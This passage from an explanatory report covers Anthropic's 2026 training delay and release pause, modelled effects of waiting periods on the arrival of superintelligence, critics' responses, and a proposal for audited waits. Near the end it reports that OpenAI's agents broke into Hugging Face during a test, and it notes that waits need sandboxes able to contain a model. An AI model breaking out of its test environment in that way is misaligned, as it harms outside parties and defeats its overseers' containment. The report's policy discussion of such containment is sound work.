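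Of the four, the release pause has the most direct effect on staged rollout. Anthropic found that its classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause is stricter than its approach to Fable 5 in June, but as with the Chrome pilot, Anthropic will judge for itself when the classifiers are good enough. Outsiders also can't yet see much effect on its schedule, because the next Fable would not have been due until 17 January 2027 if Anthropic had repeated its last gap of 69 days.

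Anthropic delayed the training mainly to give itself time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead.

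Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a careful company may lose less from a short delay than the prisoner's dilemma implies.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how the six-week training delay would affect AI progress. In its model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue, so the company would start the training run later but with better methods.

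That estimate doesn't cover the release pause, the 14-day wait, or whether six weeks is long enough to protect the weights. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may cost Anthropic a good deal commercially and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

The group expects a larger effect from waiting periods before a model is used for research, if the developer applies them to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. The 60- to 90-day wait in the table is Amodei's proposal for legislation.

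| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits add up over several generations of models, but research continues during them because staff use the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These estimates are medians from one uncertain model of how AI might develop, and the second set isn't independent of the first. Still, all of the waits are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

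In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would gain only 84 days, even if an AI that nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away and no progress happens during any of the waits. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

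Lifland is more positive about the waits and thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice for longer ones, but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers to block training or deployment until safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making their models safer, while Lifland would rather limit the computing power available for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's best practices far below what is needed. Mowshowitz also objects that a company racing to lead on safety speeds up the race to build powerful AI.

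annawang's proposal would make a wait easier to check. A developer would send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of a new model's weights, then use the model only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor could then confirm that the developer had waited and had not swapped in a different model. But the exemption for safety tests leaves a gap, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Any wait of this kind would also need a sandbox strong enough to contain the model while the clock runs.
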